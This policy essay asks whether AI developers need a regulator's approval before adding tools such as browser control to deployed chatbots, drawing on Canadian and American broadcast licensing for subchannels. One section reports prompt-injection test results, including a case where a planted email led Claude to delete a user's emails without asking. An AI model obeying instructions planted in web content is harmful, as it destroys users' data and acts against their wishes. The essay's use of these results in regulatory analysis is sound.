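# Requiring approval before a deployed AI model gains new modes or tools

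## What it would mean to license an AI service and amend the licence

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the services built on them, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Developers keep changing these services after release by adding modes (kinds of input, output or operation, such as voice, image editing or working unattended) and tools (outside software or data that the model can use, such as a web browser, a code runner or a user's email account). Should a developer need a regulator's approval before it adds a mode or tool to a deployed model, meaning one that people outside the company can already use?

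One such addition came on 15 October 2026, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT's Chrome extension access to the user's open tabs, as Rijo (2026) reported in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*. In Chat mode, ChatGPT can read the tabs and gather information from them. In Work mode, it can also click, type and submit, usually on pages where the user has already signed in. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT can now do more in Google Chrome*, gives the example of pulling receipts out of Gmail and submitting them on an employer's reimbursement page. Gangwar says the new features are available on every plan, including the free one, though Rijo finds it unclear whether that includes tab control. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) had covered a similar feature for Gemini in January, and Anthropic had announced the general release of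 its own Chrome extension on 26 August.

### The model and the service around it

A model, in the narrow sense, is a very large set of numbers and the recipe for computing with them. Training sets these numbers, called weights or parameters, and they usually stay fixed once the model is in use. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and standards documents for how they distinguish a model from the system around it. They found the common definitions muddled and proposed their own. They define an AI model as trained parameters and their architecture. They define an AI system as one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects these to any other components. "Service" is a plainer word for a system that a company offers to users.

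They then sorted the parts of a chatbot into model and service. The model includes the weights and any adapter, which is a small set of extra trained weights that a developer attaches to the original ones. The service includes the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation and any database the chatbot searches for answers. Filters on inputs and outputs could belong to either, depending on whether they contain trained parameters.

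Browser control is part of the service built around the model. As Sun and colleagues put it, "The capacity to act resides in the system, not in the model." A language model only turns input into output. To let it use a browser, a developer writes software that describes the browser's functions to the model, checks the output for a request to use one of them, performs the click or keystroke, and feeds the resulting page back in as new input. This repeats until the task is done. None of it requires changing the model's weights.

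The October change to ChatGPT, which let it control Chrome tabs, looks like an addition of this kind. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list new models for Work on 29 September and 26 October and none between those dates, so the same models were probably running the day before the change and the day after. The entries for 15 October cover new voices, a plan for academic laboratories and the end of a cap on user-made websites, but not the Chrome change.

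Other updates change both the service's features and the model. The new voices came with a new model, GPT-Live-1.1, and a developer can also add a tool, retrain the model to use it better and release both together. A licence for the whole service would cover all of these cases, while one for the weights alone would probably have missed the October change.

At least one court has already considered what developers built around a model. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court faulted the developers because the components they had added drew this behaviour out of the model.

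### What changes for users when the weights do not

Before ChatGPT had browser control, it could draft a message, but the user had to send it. Now ChatGPT can send it too. A browser also lets a chatbot use software that nobody has connected to it, so the service can now attempt roughly anything the user can do by clicking. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* mentions internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals, all of which Claude can operate with the user's existing logins.

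Additions can also make a model better at tasks it could already do. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites work on techniques that improve performance without expensive retraining. Davidson and colleagues, who did that work, measured each technique by the extra training computation that would have produced the same improvement. Most were equivalent to increasing training computation more than fivefold, and many to increasing it more than twentyfold. Some of the techniques, such as fine-tuning (a short round of further training), change the model's weights, but scaffolding, which is software wrapped around the model to help it work through a task, does not.

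Adding the browser also exposes the service to prompt injection. Any page the service visits may contain planted instructions, which the model may follow instead of the user's. Anthropic counts this among the most significant security problems for AI that works in a browser.

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes how the company tested for prompt injection in August 2025, when it first offered browser control to 1,000 subscribers. Its testers ran 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. In one attack that succeeded without the safeguards, an email told Claude to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking.

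For the general release a year later, Anthropic tested with stronger attacks. Of those that reached the model, Claude Opus 5, 3.8% succeeded when it ran without added safeguards. None succeeded once Anthropic had added probes, which scan web content for planted instructions, and a classifier, which checks each action against the user's request before it runs. Both runs used Opus 5, and only the service around it differed. These are Anthropic's own figures, and its *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*, about a second browser tool released the same day, says the safeguards cannot eliminate the risk. Still, a regulator who had examined and approved Opus 5 by itself would have learned little about either success rate.

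### Licence, condition and amendment

A licence is a regulator's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. A condition of licence is a binding term that states what the holder may or must do. A licence amendment is a formal change to what the licence allows, which the regulator makes on the holder's application. While the regulator considers the application, the holder can normally continue doing what the licence already covers but must wait to begin the new activity.

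The parts of a licence are easier to see in an imaginary example than in current proposals for licensing frontier AI. Suppose a licence lets a company offer a chatbot that converses in text, reads uploaded files and searches the web, on the condition that it doesn't act in users' accounts. To add browser control, the company applies for an amendment and sends the regulator a description of the tool, a statement of who will get it and the results of its own tests. The regulator can refuse, agree, or agree with new conditions.

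Some limits that developers have imposed on themselves would make plausible licence conditions. In its pilot, Anthropic had Claude ask the user before publishing anything, buying anything or sharing personal data, and blocked it from financial websites. Anthropic says that Claude's separate browser in the Cowork desktop app leaves out the user's logins for banking, email and single sign-on unless the user chooses to include them. Under a licence, a company could not drop such limits on its own. Anthropic loosened one at the general release, when Claude stopped needing the user's approval for actions that the classifier rates as safe, though users can switch this automatic approval off. A licence would have to settle in advance whether loosening a limit counts as adding a mode. It probably should count, since working unattended is a mode.

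Such a licence binds the company that develops the model and runs the service, but many other organisations build on the same models. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows customers to modify models, grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 late that year, according to Williams and colleagues. One of these customers could itself connect a model to a browser, and an amendment rule written for ChatGPT would not apply.

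### Four ways to treat a later change

A regulator has broadly four ways to deal with an addition to a service that is already running.

| Treatment | What the developer must do before launch | What happens to browser control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior approval | Apply, then wait for the regulator to say yes | It stays off until the regulator decides |
| Standing authority within limits | Check that the change belongs to a class the regulator has already allowed | It launches at once if the limits cover acting in signed-in pages, and otherwise needs approval |
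| Notification | Tell the regulator or the public | It launches on the developer's own date |
| No duty until harm occurs | Nothing specific to the change | It launches, and courts deal with any damage later |

Prior approval is the only one of these under which a company can't release an addition if the regulator doesn't respond. That is its whole appeal, and companies dislike it for the same reason, because a slow or understaffed regulator blocks good additions as well as bad ones.

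Standing authority avoids the wait by giving permission once, in general terms, so much depends on how the regulator draws the limits. Williams and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for companies that modify another developer's model. The original developer produces a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for its intended use, and the modifying company meets its duty by showing that the changed model stays within the bounds of that argument. They also suggest that the original developer build in "buffers", or room for later gains in capability. The safety case would leave room for browser control if the developer had assumed it from the start, but not if the developer had assumed a text-only chatbot.

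Notification lets the regulator know who is changing what. Williams and colleagues think this is useful even without further requirements, because it helps officials judge whether they need stricter rules. But notification alone does not prevent a company from making a change. Under their proposal, a company whose modification may have raised the risk too far would have to register it and also show either that the risk is still acceptable or that new measures reduce it.

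Leaving matters until harm occurs means relying mainly on tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. "No duty" is a slight simplification, because everyone already has a general duty to take reasonable care, but nothing obliges the developer to do anything in particular when it adds a tool. The advantages of this approach are that it covers dangers no rule-writer foresaw and imposes no burden where a feared danger never arrives. But Williams and colleagues point out that an injured person knows far less than the developer about how the model works and may be unable to prove carelessness, and that courts develop this law slowly. Compensation is also a poor remedy when the harm is too large for any company to pay for.

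A regime that combines these treatments needs a screening test, a set of questions used to decide whether a proposed change needs prior approval or can go ahead under a lighter rule. Statutes often set the threshold at a "substantial modification", a phrase whose definition varies between laws.

### Four tests for prior approval

Prior approval works only if somebody can recognise a risky change beforehand. Williams and colleagues distinguish specific criteria, such as the amount of computation a company used to modify a model, from general ones, such as whether the company has reason to believe that the risk has become unacceptable. Specific criteria are easier to apply but go out of date, while general criteria stay closer to the rule's purpose, but companies cannot always tell whether they apply. Another approach, which Sun and colleagues attribute to Hacker and Holweg, classes new standing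 instructions and document search as insubstantial changes and heavy retraining as substantial. A screening test based on this approach could easily exempt browser control from approval, because adding it does not change the model's weights.

Distinguishing between reading tabs and acting in them would cover the October change. It would help less with OpenAI's release the next day, which made GPT-6 Pro better at using plugins and let it run several agents in parallel on one task. That might be a new mode or an improvement to an old one.

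A regulator can study a complete application carefully and still miss a danger, because the result depends on the tests. When Anthropic ran its original set of browser attacks against Opus 5, none succeeded, even without the probes and the classifier. The 3.8% appeared only with newer attacks that professional testers had devised, so a reviewer using only the older set would have seen no successful attacks. In its pilot, Anthropic also warned that internal testing cannot reproduce how people really browse. That is a reason to release a tool to a small group first, but it makes the decision harder for a regulator who must rule before anyone outside the company has used the tool.

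The regulator must also reach its decision before the public gets the tool, which prior approval guarantees in principle, and while its findings still describe the service people will use. In the autumn of 2026, ChatGPT Work gained two new models 27 days apart. If a two-month review of browser control had begun when the first model arrived, the second would have joined the service before the review ended, and the regulator would then have had to decide whether its findings still held.

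The final criterion for judging a regime is how much it delays harmless changes. OpenAI added interactive flashcards to ChatGPT on 22 September and a way to scan several pages into one document on 1 October. A rule that covered every addition would put flashcards in the same approval queue as control of a signed-in browser. Narrowing the rule would shorten the queue but make it more likely that a dangerous change escapes review. More thorough testing would find more problems but take longer. A regime that does well on one criterion may therefore do worse on another.

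Broadcasting regulators face an older and simpler version of the same problem, in which a licensed carrier gains services after it has been approved. A digital television station can send several programme services, or subchannels, in a single signal, which is called multiplexing. Canadian stations must obtain a licence amendment before they add a subchannel.

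## Canadian television stations: an amendment before adding subchannels

The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC) licenses Canada's television stations. A station that wants to add a second programme service, or subchannel, to its digital signal applies to the CRTC, which posts the application for public comment and then rules on it. One television channel can carry a single high-definition picture or up to five of lower quality, according to the CRTC's *A licensing policy to oversee the transition from analog to digital* (2002). The station may already have the equipment it needs, since adding a subchannel to a working digital transmitter mostly means encoding two services into one data stream. Similarly, a developer can add browser control to a chatbot without changing the model's weights. In both cases, someone has to decide whether the original permission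 covers the new use.

### The power to amend a licence

The CRTC's power comes from section 9(1) of the Broadcasting Act. According to Decision 2020-391, which concerned a group of Corus Entertainment's stations, this section then allowed the CRTC to issue licences for up to seven years, attach conditions that suited the licensee's circumstances and furthered the Act's broadcasting policy, and amend those conditions when the licensee applied (CRTC, 2020). Permission to multiplex was one such condition. A station also needed technical approval. The CRTC (2012) reminded a station in Leamington, Ontario, that its permission would take effect only after the Department of Industry confirmed that the station met the technical requirements and would get a broadcasting certificate.

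The Online Streaming Act, which came into force on 27 April 2023, amended the Act and turned existing conditions of licence into "conditions of service". The CRTC (2023) explained that the law now treats most of them as if the CRTC had imposed them by order under a new section 9.1. But stations still hold licences and the CRTC still amends them. In July 2025 it cited subsection 9(1) when it changed the technical terms of a Vancouver station's licence (CRTC, 2025). Corus's permission to multiplex is therefore probably a condition of service today, and a new applicant might be asking for a change to an order as well as, or instead of, a change to its licence. This is an inference, because neither of these later decisions concerned multiplexing. In practice, a station still seems to need approval before it adds subchannels.

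Licence renewal gives a regulator another chance to review how a station has changed, but fewer licences now come up for renewal. Prescott's *CRTC releases new policy to modernize radio processes* reports that in October 2025 the CRTC adopted indefinite terms for all radio licences except those of the public broadcaster, the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC). Television licences still expire, but the CRTC has extended those of the large groups, including Corus, from September 2026 to August 2027 through an administrative renewal, according to Cartt.ca's *CRTC administratively renews broadcasting licences to August 2027*. If a licence never comes up for renewal, an application to amend it may be the only regular occasion for review.

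### Why the CRTC wanted to see each subchannel

The 2002 policy, Public Notice 2002-31, set the rule before digital television had begun in Canada. The CRTC said it would consider subchannels case by case and license them separately from the station's main channel, generally with the same Canadian content requirements. A subchannel had to contribute positively to Canadian broadcasting. The CRTC would prefer new and innovative services to ones that duplicated existing channels, and no subchannel could take precedence over the high-definition version of a programme where one existed.

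Much of this was about protecting other broadcasters. Pelmorex, which runs weather channels, had warned that letting every station add four services would have a "catastrophic impact" on Canadian pay and specialty television, the channels people get through cable or satellite. It was especially worried about a looser test, which it attributed to the Canadian Association of Broadcasters, that would only require a subchannel to add to, supplement or relate to the station's main service. Almost any subchannel could meet that test. The CRTC shared the concern and said it would review applications one at a time to protect the industry's existing structure.

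The CRTC preferred high definition for a different reason, which was to encourage Canadians to buy digital sets. It feared they would have less incentive to buy them if stations used their channels for several standard-definition pictures instead of one in high definition.

The same notice let broadcasters use spare capacity in the signal for data services without prior approval. The CRTC expected data to remain a minor adjunct to television programmes and foresaw no significant policy concerns. Broadcasters had to make sure that data did not degrade the picture, and the CRTC would monitor developments and examine problems as they arose. It therefore required approval for subchannels but left data to later supervision, because it expected less trouble from data. An AI regulator could sort modes and tools in the same way, though it would be relying on a forecast. When the CRTC made its forecast,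 it admitted that nobody in Canada had any experience of sending data this way.

The policy also allowed a station with both an analog and a digital licence to broadcast up to 14 hours a week of digital programmes that it did not show on its analog channel, without seeking approval for each one. At least half had to be Canadian, and all had to be in high definition.

These aims were all cultural or economic. The CRTC did not test for physical danger and had little reason to. An unwelcome subchannel can take viewers and advertising from a competitor or make the main picture worse, but it does not injure anyone, and the station can switch it off. The Canadian cases can therefore show how an approval process runs, how long it takes and what sort of information it brings out, but not whether it catches dangerous additions.

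### Encouragement without a general permission

By 2009 the CRTC had come to see multiplexing as a way to save money. Stations in the larger markets had to convert to digital by 31 August 2011, and many faced large bills for new transmitters. In policies issued in 2009 and 2010, the CRTC encouraged broadcasters to share digital signals to delay or reduce this spending. The CRTC's *Analog transmitters mandated for digital conversion* (September 2010) listed additional services through multiplexing among the benefits of going digital.

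The CRTC's *Revised licensing framework for over-the-air digital television services* (2010) also simplified the paperwork. Under the 2002 policy, a station needed a separate licence for digital broadcasting. Under the new framework, it needed only an amendment to its existing licence. The CRTC also said that it would consider applications from one or several broadcasters to share a digital transmitter. However, stations that moved to the new framework lost the 14 hours a week of separate digital programmes.

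Bell, the telecommunications company, wanted the CRTC to go further and add a general authorization to broadcasters' licences as a standard condition, so that nobody would have to apply for a digital transmitter. The CRTC refused, saying that each authorization is based on the area a particular transmitter covers, which depends on technical details that differ between transmitters. It promised instead to process applications that raised no significant issues "as expeditiously as possible", but did not give a number of days.

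This argument for individual review is reasonable where the effects of a change depend on local facts. It is weaker when a station adds a subchannel to a transmitter it already runs, because the signal still reaches the same places. It is strong again when a broadcaster moves an existing service from one transmitter to another, as Corus later did.

The CRTC's encouragement of multiplexing had little effect at first. In the summer of 2012, Fagstein's *The beginning of the end for over-the-air TV*, a blog post on the closure of more than 600 CBC transmitters, noted that the CRTC had recommended multiplexing but had not yet authorized any station to do it, and that it was unclear how the licensing would work. The CBC also held back because it had tested two high-definition services in one channel and found that the picture became less clear. It told the CRTC that it had no intention of degrading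 its signal. According to NetNewsLedger's *Television in Thunder Bay Set to Change*, when the CRTC let a Thunder Bay station leave the CBC network, it still encouraged the station and the CBC to consider multiplexing as an alternative.

### Leamington's four services

The first approval went to CFTV-TV, a low-power community station in Leamington. Its owner, Southshore Broadcasting, wanted to add a digital transmitter and carry four services on it. The first would continue the station's community programming. The second would broadcast local French-language programmes from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. and Spanish-language programmes overnight. The third would combine programmes for people with disabilities with programmes from the Caldwell First Nation, and the fourth would show council meetings, public notices and other municipal material. Southshore told the CRTC that the station needed these changes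 to remain viable. Several people or organisations wrote in support.

The CRTC posted the application on 16 March 2012 and approved it on 17 August, 154 days later. It readily concluded that the services would make a positive contribution, since they would bring much more local programming to the area, some of it for audiences that nobody else served well. Under the 2002 policy, Southshore would have needed a separate licence for each service. The CRTC decided that one licence was enough, noting that pay and specialty channels could by then add multiplexed services at their own discretion.

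Southshore already had to devote at least 80% of its broadcast year to Canadian programmes and at least 60% to local ones. The CRTC required each of the station's four services to meet both quotas separately, so Southshore could not run three very local services and fill the fourth with imports. An AI regulator could apply the same rule. If a licence capped the success rate of prompt-injection attacks, browser control would have to meet the cap by itself, however well the chatbot's other tools performed.

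The condition of licence allows "up to four" services and lists the kinds of programming they may offer. Southshore can therefore change its programmes or run three services instead of four, but it would presumably have to apply again before starting a sports channel. The CRTC said it had based its approval on the specific circumstances of the request and would continue to judge future requests case by case.

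The CRTC's review was only part of the wait. In April 2013, eight months after the approval, Southshore was still planning to begin multiplexing later that year, according to The Wire Report's *Southshore plans multiplexing, says it’s a more efficient use of spectrum* (2013). A small community station can take a while to install a transmitter. An AI developer would often have finished the software before applying, in which case a five-month review would delay its release by the full five months.

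### Thirteen Corus signals on six transmitters

In a quite different request in 2020, Corus, which owns the Global television network, proposed to close seven transmitters in Ontario and British Columbia and send their signals as subchannels from six others. The government was moving television stations out of the 600 MHz band to make room for mobile phones, and Corus would have had to pay for changes to its transmitters while also maintaining old ones. Viewers would get no new programmes, since nearly everything on the subchannels was a local version of Global.

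Such a request fitted badly with the 2002 policy, in which the CRTC had preferred new services to duplicates. The CRTC mentioned that preference in the background to its decision but did not apply it. Instead, it examined whether Corus's circumstances favoured approval, whether viewers would lose reception or picture quality, and whether cable and satellite companies would be harmed. Because the CRTC reviewed applications case by case, it could change the test without changing the rule. That flexibility is useful to a regulator that cannot foresee every kind of application, but an applicant who had read only the 2002 policy would have prepared for the wrong questions.

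On the first issue, the CRTC accepted that Corus was under financial pressure. Its conventional stations had reported falling revenue and operating losses from 2015 to 2019, and Corus had $1.7 billion in long-term debt. Corus did not estimate how much multiplexing would save, but the CRTC approved the applications on the general ground that shared transmitters cost less.

Two members of the public objected. One opposed all four of Corus's applications because they would make Global harder to receive over the air. The other lived in a rural area without mobile, cable or internet service and said that the Bancroft transmitter, one of the seven that Corus wanted to close, provided the only television signal and Canadian news there. The CRTC agreed that some people, particularly around Bancroft, would get a weaker signal or none.

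The CRTC approved the change because it thought the alternative was worse. Corus had said that it might shut down multiple transmitters if the CRTC refused. More people would then lose a signal than under the multiplexing plan, which would also give some viewers extra channels. This reasoning depends heavily on the applicant's own threat, and Corus said only that it "might" act. The threat was still believable, because Corus had already deleted 44 rebroadcasting transmitters, with the CRTC's approval, in 2019. The CRTC also couldn't have ordered the Bancroft transmitter to stay open. Fagstein reported, in covering the CBC closures, that the CRTC regards a licence as an authorization to operate a station and says it cannot force a broadcaster to run one. Refusing an amendment can therefore block an addition without keeping the old service running. An AI developer could make a similar argument,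 for instance that it will withdraw an older product unless the regulator approves the new one, and the regulator would have to judge how seriously to take it.

The CRTC spent less effort on picture quality. Corus had said in a letter that it would broadcast its multiplexed programmes in 720p, a high-definition format, and the CRTC concluded that quality would not suffer. But 720p refers to the number of lines in the picture, and quality also depends on the bitrate, the amount of data the station sends each second. Faguy had reported in *Corus proposes consolidating Global transmitters to save money* that Corus would have to lower its bitrates. In its written reasons, the CRTC did not discuss bitrates or any test of the resulting pictures.

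Quebecor, which owns the cable company Videotron, raised the most interesting objection. Canadian cable companies must carry every television station that counts as local, which depends on how far the station's signal reaches. Corus planned to move a signal that repeated its Kingston station from a transmitter in Prescott to a stronger position in Ottawa, where it would reach Videotron's service area across the river in Gatineau. The Kingston station would then count as local in Gatineau, so Videotron would have to add it to its basic package alongside Global's Ottawa service, even though the two showed essentially the same programmes apart from some advertising and news.

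Corus replied that it had not been seeking wider distribution and didn't object to exempting Videotron. It suggested using a rule that ranks stations of equal status, but the CRTC pointed out that this rule applies only when a cable company lacks the capacity to carry all its local stations, and Videotron had enough. The CRTC then approved Corus's application without fixing the problem, so Videotron would have to apply for a change to its own conditions of licence. The CRTC said it was open to considering that.

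The review worked as its supporters would hope, revealing a side effect before the change took place. This happened because the CRTC had published the plan and a company with something to lose had read it. If an AI developer applied to add browser control, a bank or a shopping site might notice a problem that neither the developer nor the regulator had considered. But publication would also reveal an unreleased feature to competitors months in advance. Corus hardly had to worry about this, because its plan to combine transmitters was of little use to competitors. A regulator could keep the application confidential, but then outsiders such as Quebecor would have no chance to comment.

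The CRTC approved all four applications on 4 December 2020, and its conditions named every signal that Corus could send from each of the six transmitters. At Peterborough, CHEX-DT may carry its own signal, the signal formerly sent by CIII-DT-27 in Peterborough, and the signal from CKWS-DT-1 in Brighton. Southshore may offer certain kinds of programming, but Corus may carry only the named services and would apparently have to return to the CRTC to replace any of them. Conditions this specific are easy to enforce, because anyone with a television can check what the transmitter sends. The equivalent in an AI licence would be a list of approved tools, and the developer would need an amendment to swap one for another.

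### How long the reviews took

The CRTC posted the Corus applications on 2 March 2020, so the public part of that review lasted 277 days. Two simpler changes took less time, which gives some idea of how much time the questions about multiplexing added. The CRTC (2010) took 80 days to approve a licence amendment for a station in Gatineau under its new digital framework, and the Vancouver change of 2025 took 68 days.

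| Request | Start of count | Approval | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital transmitter, Gatineau | Received 4 May 2010 | 23 July 2010 | 80 |
| Digital transmitter and four services, Leamington | Posted 16 March 2012 | 17 August 2012 | 154 |
| Thirteen signals on six transmitters, Corus | Posted 2 March 2020 | 4 December 2020 | 277 |
| Technical changes, Vancouver | Posted 16 May 2025 | 23 July 2025 | 68 |

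Four cases are too few for an average, and the counts do not all start at the same point. The count for Corus certainly understates the length of the whole process. Its applications have 2019 file numbers, and the letter about 720p dates from January 2020, so the CRTC had the file well before it invited comments. The review also ran through the first months of the pandemic, which may have slowed it, although the CRTC gave no reason for the length. Still, the durations follow the pattern one would expect, with the routine technical changes taking less than three months, Leamington's unopposed request five, and the request with objectors nine.

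Even the fast reviews would be slow for AI. For OpenAI to launch ChatGPT's control of Chrome tabs on 15 October 2026, its application would have had to be posted by 14 May if the review took as long as Leamington's, or by 11 January if it took as long as Corus's. In either case, OpenAI would have added a new model to the service before the review ended. Broadcasting regulators rarely face such changes during a review, because a transmitter changes little in nine months.

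### How many stations multiplex

The Leamington and Corus decisions authorized seven transmitters to multiplex. The national total may be higher, and the two decisions do not establish how many of the seven use their permission. Leamington's station now lists four subchannels, with programming close to what it proposed. In Peterborough, RabbitEars' *Digital TV Market Listings* show CIII-27 sharing channel 12 with CHEX-DT, so Corus has carried out at least part of its plan. Older descriptions of Canadian television, in which stations use subchannels only for other versions of their main channel, are out of date.

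The two approvals, more than eight years apart, added only three new programme services to Canadian television. All thirteen of the Corus signals already existed, and one of Leamington's four services continued what the station was showing before.

American stations, which mostly need no amendment, carry subchannels routinely. The approval rule may explain some of the difference, but Canadian broadcasters also had other reasons to avoid subchannels. The CBC disliked their effect on its picture and was closing transmitters to save money. More than 90% of Canadian viewers already subscribed to cable or satellite in 2012, according to Fagstein, so a channel available only by antenna would have had a small audience. The CRTC approved both requests and spent years encouraging more. If the rule did discourage broadcasters, it would mainly have kept them from applying at all, and we can't tell from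 these cases how many stations considered a subchannel and decided that it was not worth months of review.

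## American stations and Canadian cable channels: adding programming without an amendment

An American television station can add a subchannel to its signal without asking the regulator, because its licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) already covers almost anything it chooses to send, subject to a few duties. In Canada, the CRTC eventually gave cable channels a similar freedom but continued to review subchannels on over-the-air stations one application at a time. American stations and Canadian cable channels therefore both have standing authority to add programming, and comparing them with Canadian over-the-air stations gives some idea of what case-by-case review prevents.

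### What an American licence already covers

The main rule is section 73.624 of the FCC's regulations. According to CustomsMobile's *§ 73.624*, a copy checked in July 2026, each station has a 6 MHz channel and must use it to send at least one free video programme in standard definition or better. It may use the remaining capacity for "services of any nature", such as software downloads, paging and subscription video, as long as they are consistent with the public interest and do not impair the free programme.

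The FCC calls these extras "ancillary or supplementary services". The term excludes any video channel that viewers can watch for free, so a station that adds a free film channel owes no fee on it.

The station remains responsible for what it sends. If an outside company supplies a channel, the station must keep control of the material and the right to reject it. An ancillary service that resembles a service the FCC regulates elsewhere must follow the rules for that service. At renewal, a station with ancillary services has to show that all of its programme services are in the public interest, and any violations count against it. In 2001 the FCC also required noncommercial stations to use their whole digital signal primarily for noncommercial educational broadcasting. It kept the limits on advertising for everything they broadcast, but not for nonbroadcast services such as subscriptions.

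A station pays the FCC 5% of its gross revenue from an ancillary service if viewers pay for the service or an outside company pays the station to transmit the company's material. Ordinary advertising on a free service does not trigger the fee. The FCC later cut the rate to 2.5% for noncommercial stations' nonprofit educational services. By 1 December each year, a station with fee-bearing services must report what those services were, how much they earned and how much of its signal they used in the 12 months to 30 September. Under the FCC's *Fees for Ancillary and Supplementary Services Effective Today* (2008), every digital station had to file a report, even if it had no such services. The reports now contain nothing about free subchannels, and the FCC may not learn about a paid service until 14 months after it starts.

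A similar AI licence would let a developer add any tool as long as the basic chatbot stayed safe, and a payments tool would have to follow payments law. But the FCC can be this permissive partly because a television channel carries only about 19.4 megabits per second under the current standard, so a new subchannel has to take capacity from the others, whereas adding browser control to an AI model has no such limit.

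### FM subcarriers before and after 1983

Until 1983, the FCC required radio stations to get separate authorization for a similar addition. An FM station can send a second signal, called a subcarrier, that ordinary radios do not play. Stations used subcarriers for services such as background music for shops and readings for blind listeners. The FCC then dropped the requirement for AM and FM stations, except for certain uses it already regulated, such as carrying messages for paying customers as a telephone company does. A television station may likewise add what it wants, but it must follow the rules for any regulated service it adds.

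The old requirement did not prevent misuse. In 1966 the FCC revoked the licence of WCLM, a Chicago station accused of, among other things, using its subcarrier to send horse-racing information to illegal bookmakers. Authorizing a subcarrier could not determine what a station would later send over it. An AI regulator that approved browser control before launch would have the same difficulty, because much of the danger depends on what people use it for.

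### When an American station still has to ask

Most of the remaining approvals concern the move to a new broadcasting standard, ATSC 3.0. Older televisions cannot receive it without extra equipment, and a station cannot send the old and new formats from one transmitter on the same channel. With few exceptions, a station that converts its transmitter must therefore find another local station, called a host, to carry its main channel in the old format, and it needs the FCC's approval to do so.

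The FCC's *Authorizing Permissive Use of the "Next Generation" Broadcast Television Standard* (2023) confirmed that a station can add channels on its own transmitter without review, even under the new standard. The order also allowed a station to apply once to have its licence cover subchannels that it moves to a host. Before then, a station that wanted this coverage had to request temporary permissions lasting six months each, which the FCC found burdensome for itself and for broadcasters.

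Two stations can make a private contract instead of filing the application, but the host is then legally responsible for the subchannel. According to the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), fear of this liability had made stations reluctant to act as hosts. When the subchannel is on the licence of the station that produces it, that station remains responsible. An AI regulator would similarly have to decide which company is responsible when one adds a tool to another's model.

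The FCC reviewed these moves because a different transmitter reaches different homes, so some viewers lose a channel and others come to rely on one that may disappear after the transition. Even viewers who keep the channel must rescan for it. The FCC expedites an application if the station's main channel, in the old format, will still reach at least 95% of the people it served before. Below that threshold, the applicant must make a stronger case and the FCC decides individually, a rule it repeated in a later notice (FCC, 2025).

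Second, the FCC did not want stations to use several hosts to gain more capacity than one channel provides. A station can show that it is within the limit by pointing to the channels it carried before it converted, or to another station that has carried a similar set at the same picture resolutions. The NAB wanted stations only to certify compliance and to provide details if someone complained. The FCC refused because outsiders would need the details to make an informed objection. It also reasoned that a station would have to gather the same information before it could honestly certify compliance, so publishing it would take little extra work. The same argument applies to a developer that tests a new tool before declaring it safe.

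Once a hosted subchannel is on the licence, some changes to it need only a notice.

| Change | What the station must do |
| --- | --- |
| Add a subchannel on its own transmitter | Nothing beforehand |
| Change a hosted subchannel's network or content without using more capacity | Update a public document and email the FCC |
| Drop a hosted subchannel | Update the document and email the FCC |
| Move a hosted subchannel to another host, or use more capacity | Apply and wait for approval |

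An American station can therefore replace a hosted film channel with a shopping channel by sending an email, whereas Corus would apparently need the CRTC's permission to replace any of its named signals. The FCC's screening test depends on capacity and location, which outsiders can check, and it works because the FCC has decided that changes to these are the ones that matter. An AI regulator could write an equally clear test, such as whether a tool can act in a signed-in account, but it would first need to know that this ability is what makes a tool dangerous.

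The FCC also refused to give stations staying in the old format general permission to move their own subchannels to other stations, which some had wanted to do to make room for guests. Only one station had ever asked to do this, and its market had begun the transition without the move. The FCC thought a general rule could let stations collect extra capacity, so it offered temporary 180-day permissions for the rare cases that might need them.

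The hosting rules are due to end with the transition, but nobody knows when that will be. In February 2025 the NAB asked the FCC to require the switch. Broadcasters have proposed ending the old format in the 55 largest markets by the end of 2028 and everywhere else by the end of 2030. *LPTV Advocates Continue to Push for Voluntary 1.0 Shutdown* (Butts, 2026) reported on 3 November that the FCC had not made a final decision and that those dates were unlikely to hold.

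### How Canadian cable channels gained the same freedom

Canadian pay and specialty channels also started out under case-by-case review. The CRTC's *Broadcasting Decisions 2000* lists three consecutive rulings on extra channels. The CRTC refused to let The Sports Network (TSN) open a second channel to repeat its programmes from the previous seven days. It also refused a request from MuchMusic, a music channel, for up to five repeat channels. But it allowed Sportsnet, another sports channel, to send all four of its existing regional feeds to the same cable or satellite company, provided it sent them digitally.

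The difference may be that Sportsnet's feeds already existed, while TSN and MuchMusic were proposing new channels of repeats. Two years later the CRTC added a preference for new services over duplicates to its policy for stations. A refusal could take as long as an approval. The CRTC (2000) announced MuchMusic's application on 12 July 1999 and turned it down on 13 January 2000, 185 days later.

TSN did not ask the CRTC before sending out two national feeds at once, each with a different hockey game. It did this at least three times between October and December 2005, according to Cartt.ca. The CBC complained in January 2006 that TSN's licence did not allow two simultaneous feeds that viewers in the same market could receive. On 23 May 2006 the CRTC (2006) agreed and told TSN to obtain authorization before doing it again. The Wire Report's *CRTC rules against TSN, but leaves door open for future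 multiplexing* likened the ruling to a slap on the wrist.

TSN made the change without the prior approval it needed. A competitor noticed, and the CRTC ruled about five months after the period covered by the complaint. No lasting harm followed, because TSN could go back to one feed. An AI developer that misread its licence could withdraw a browser tool just as quickly, but it couldn't undo what the tool had already sent or deleted.

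TSN applied for permission on 2 June, ten days after the ruling (CBC/Radio-Canada, 2006). On 9 November, 160 days after the application, the CRTC (2006) approved multiple feeds on digital systems only. The Leamington station later waited about as long for its four services.

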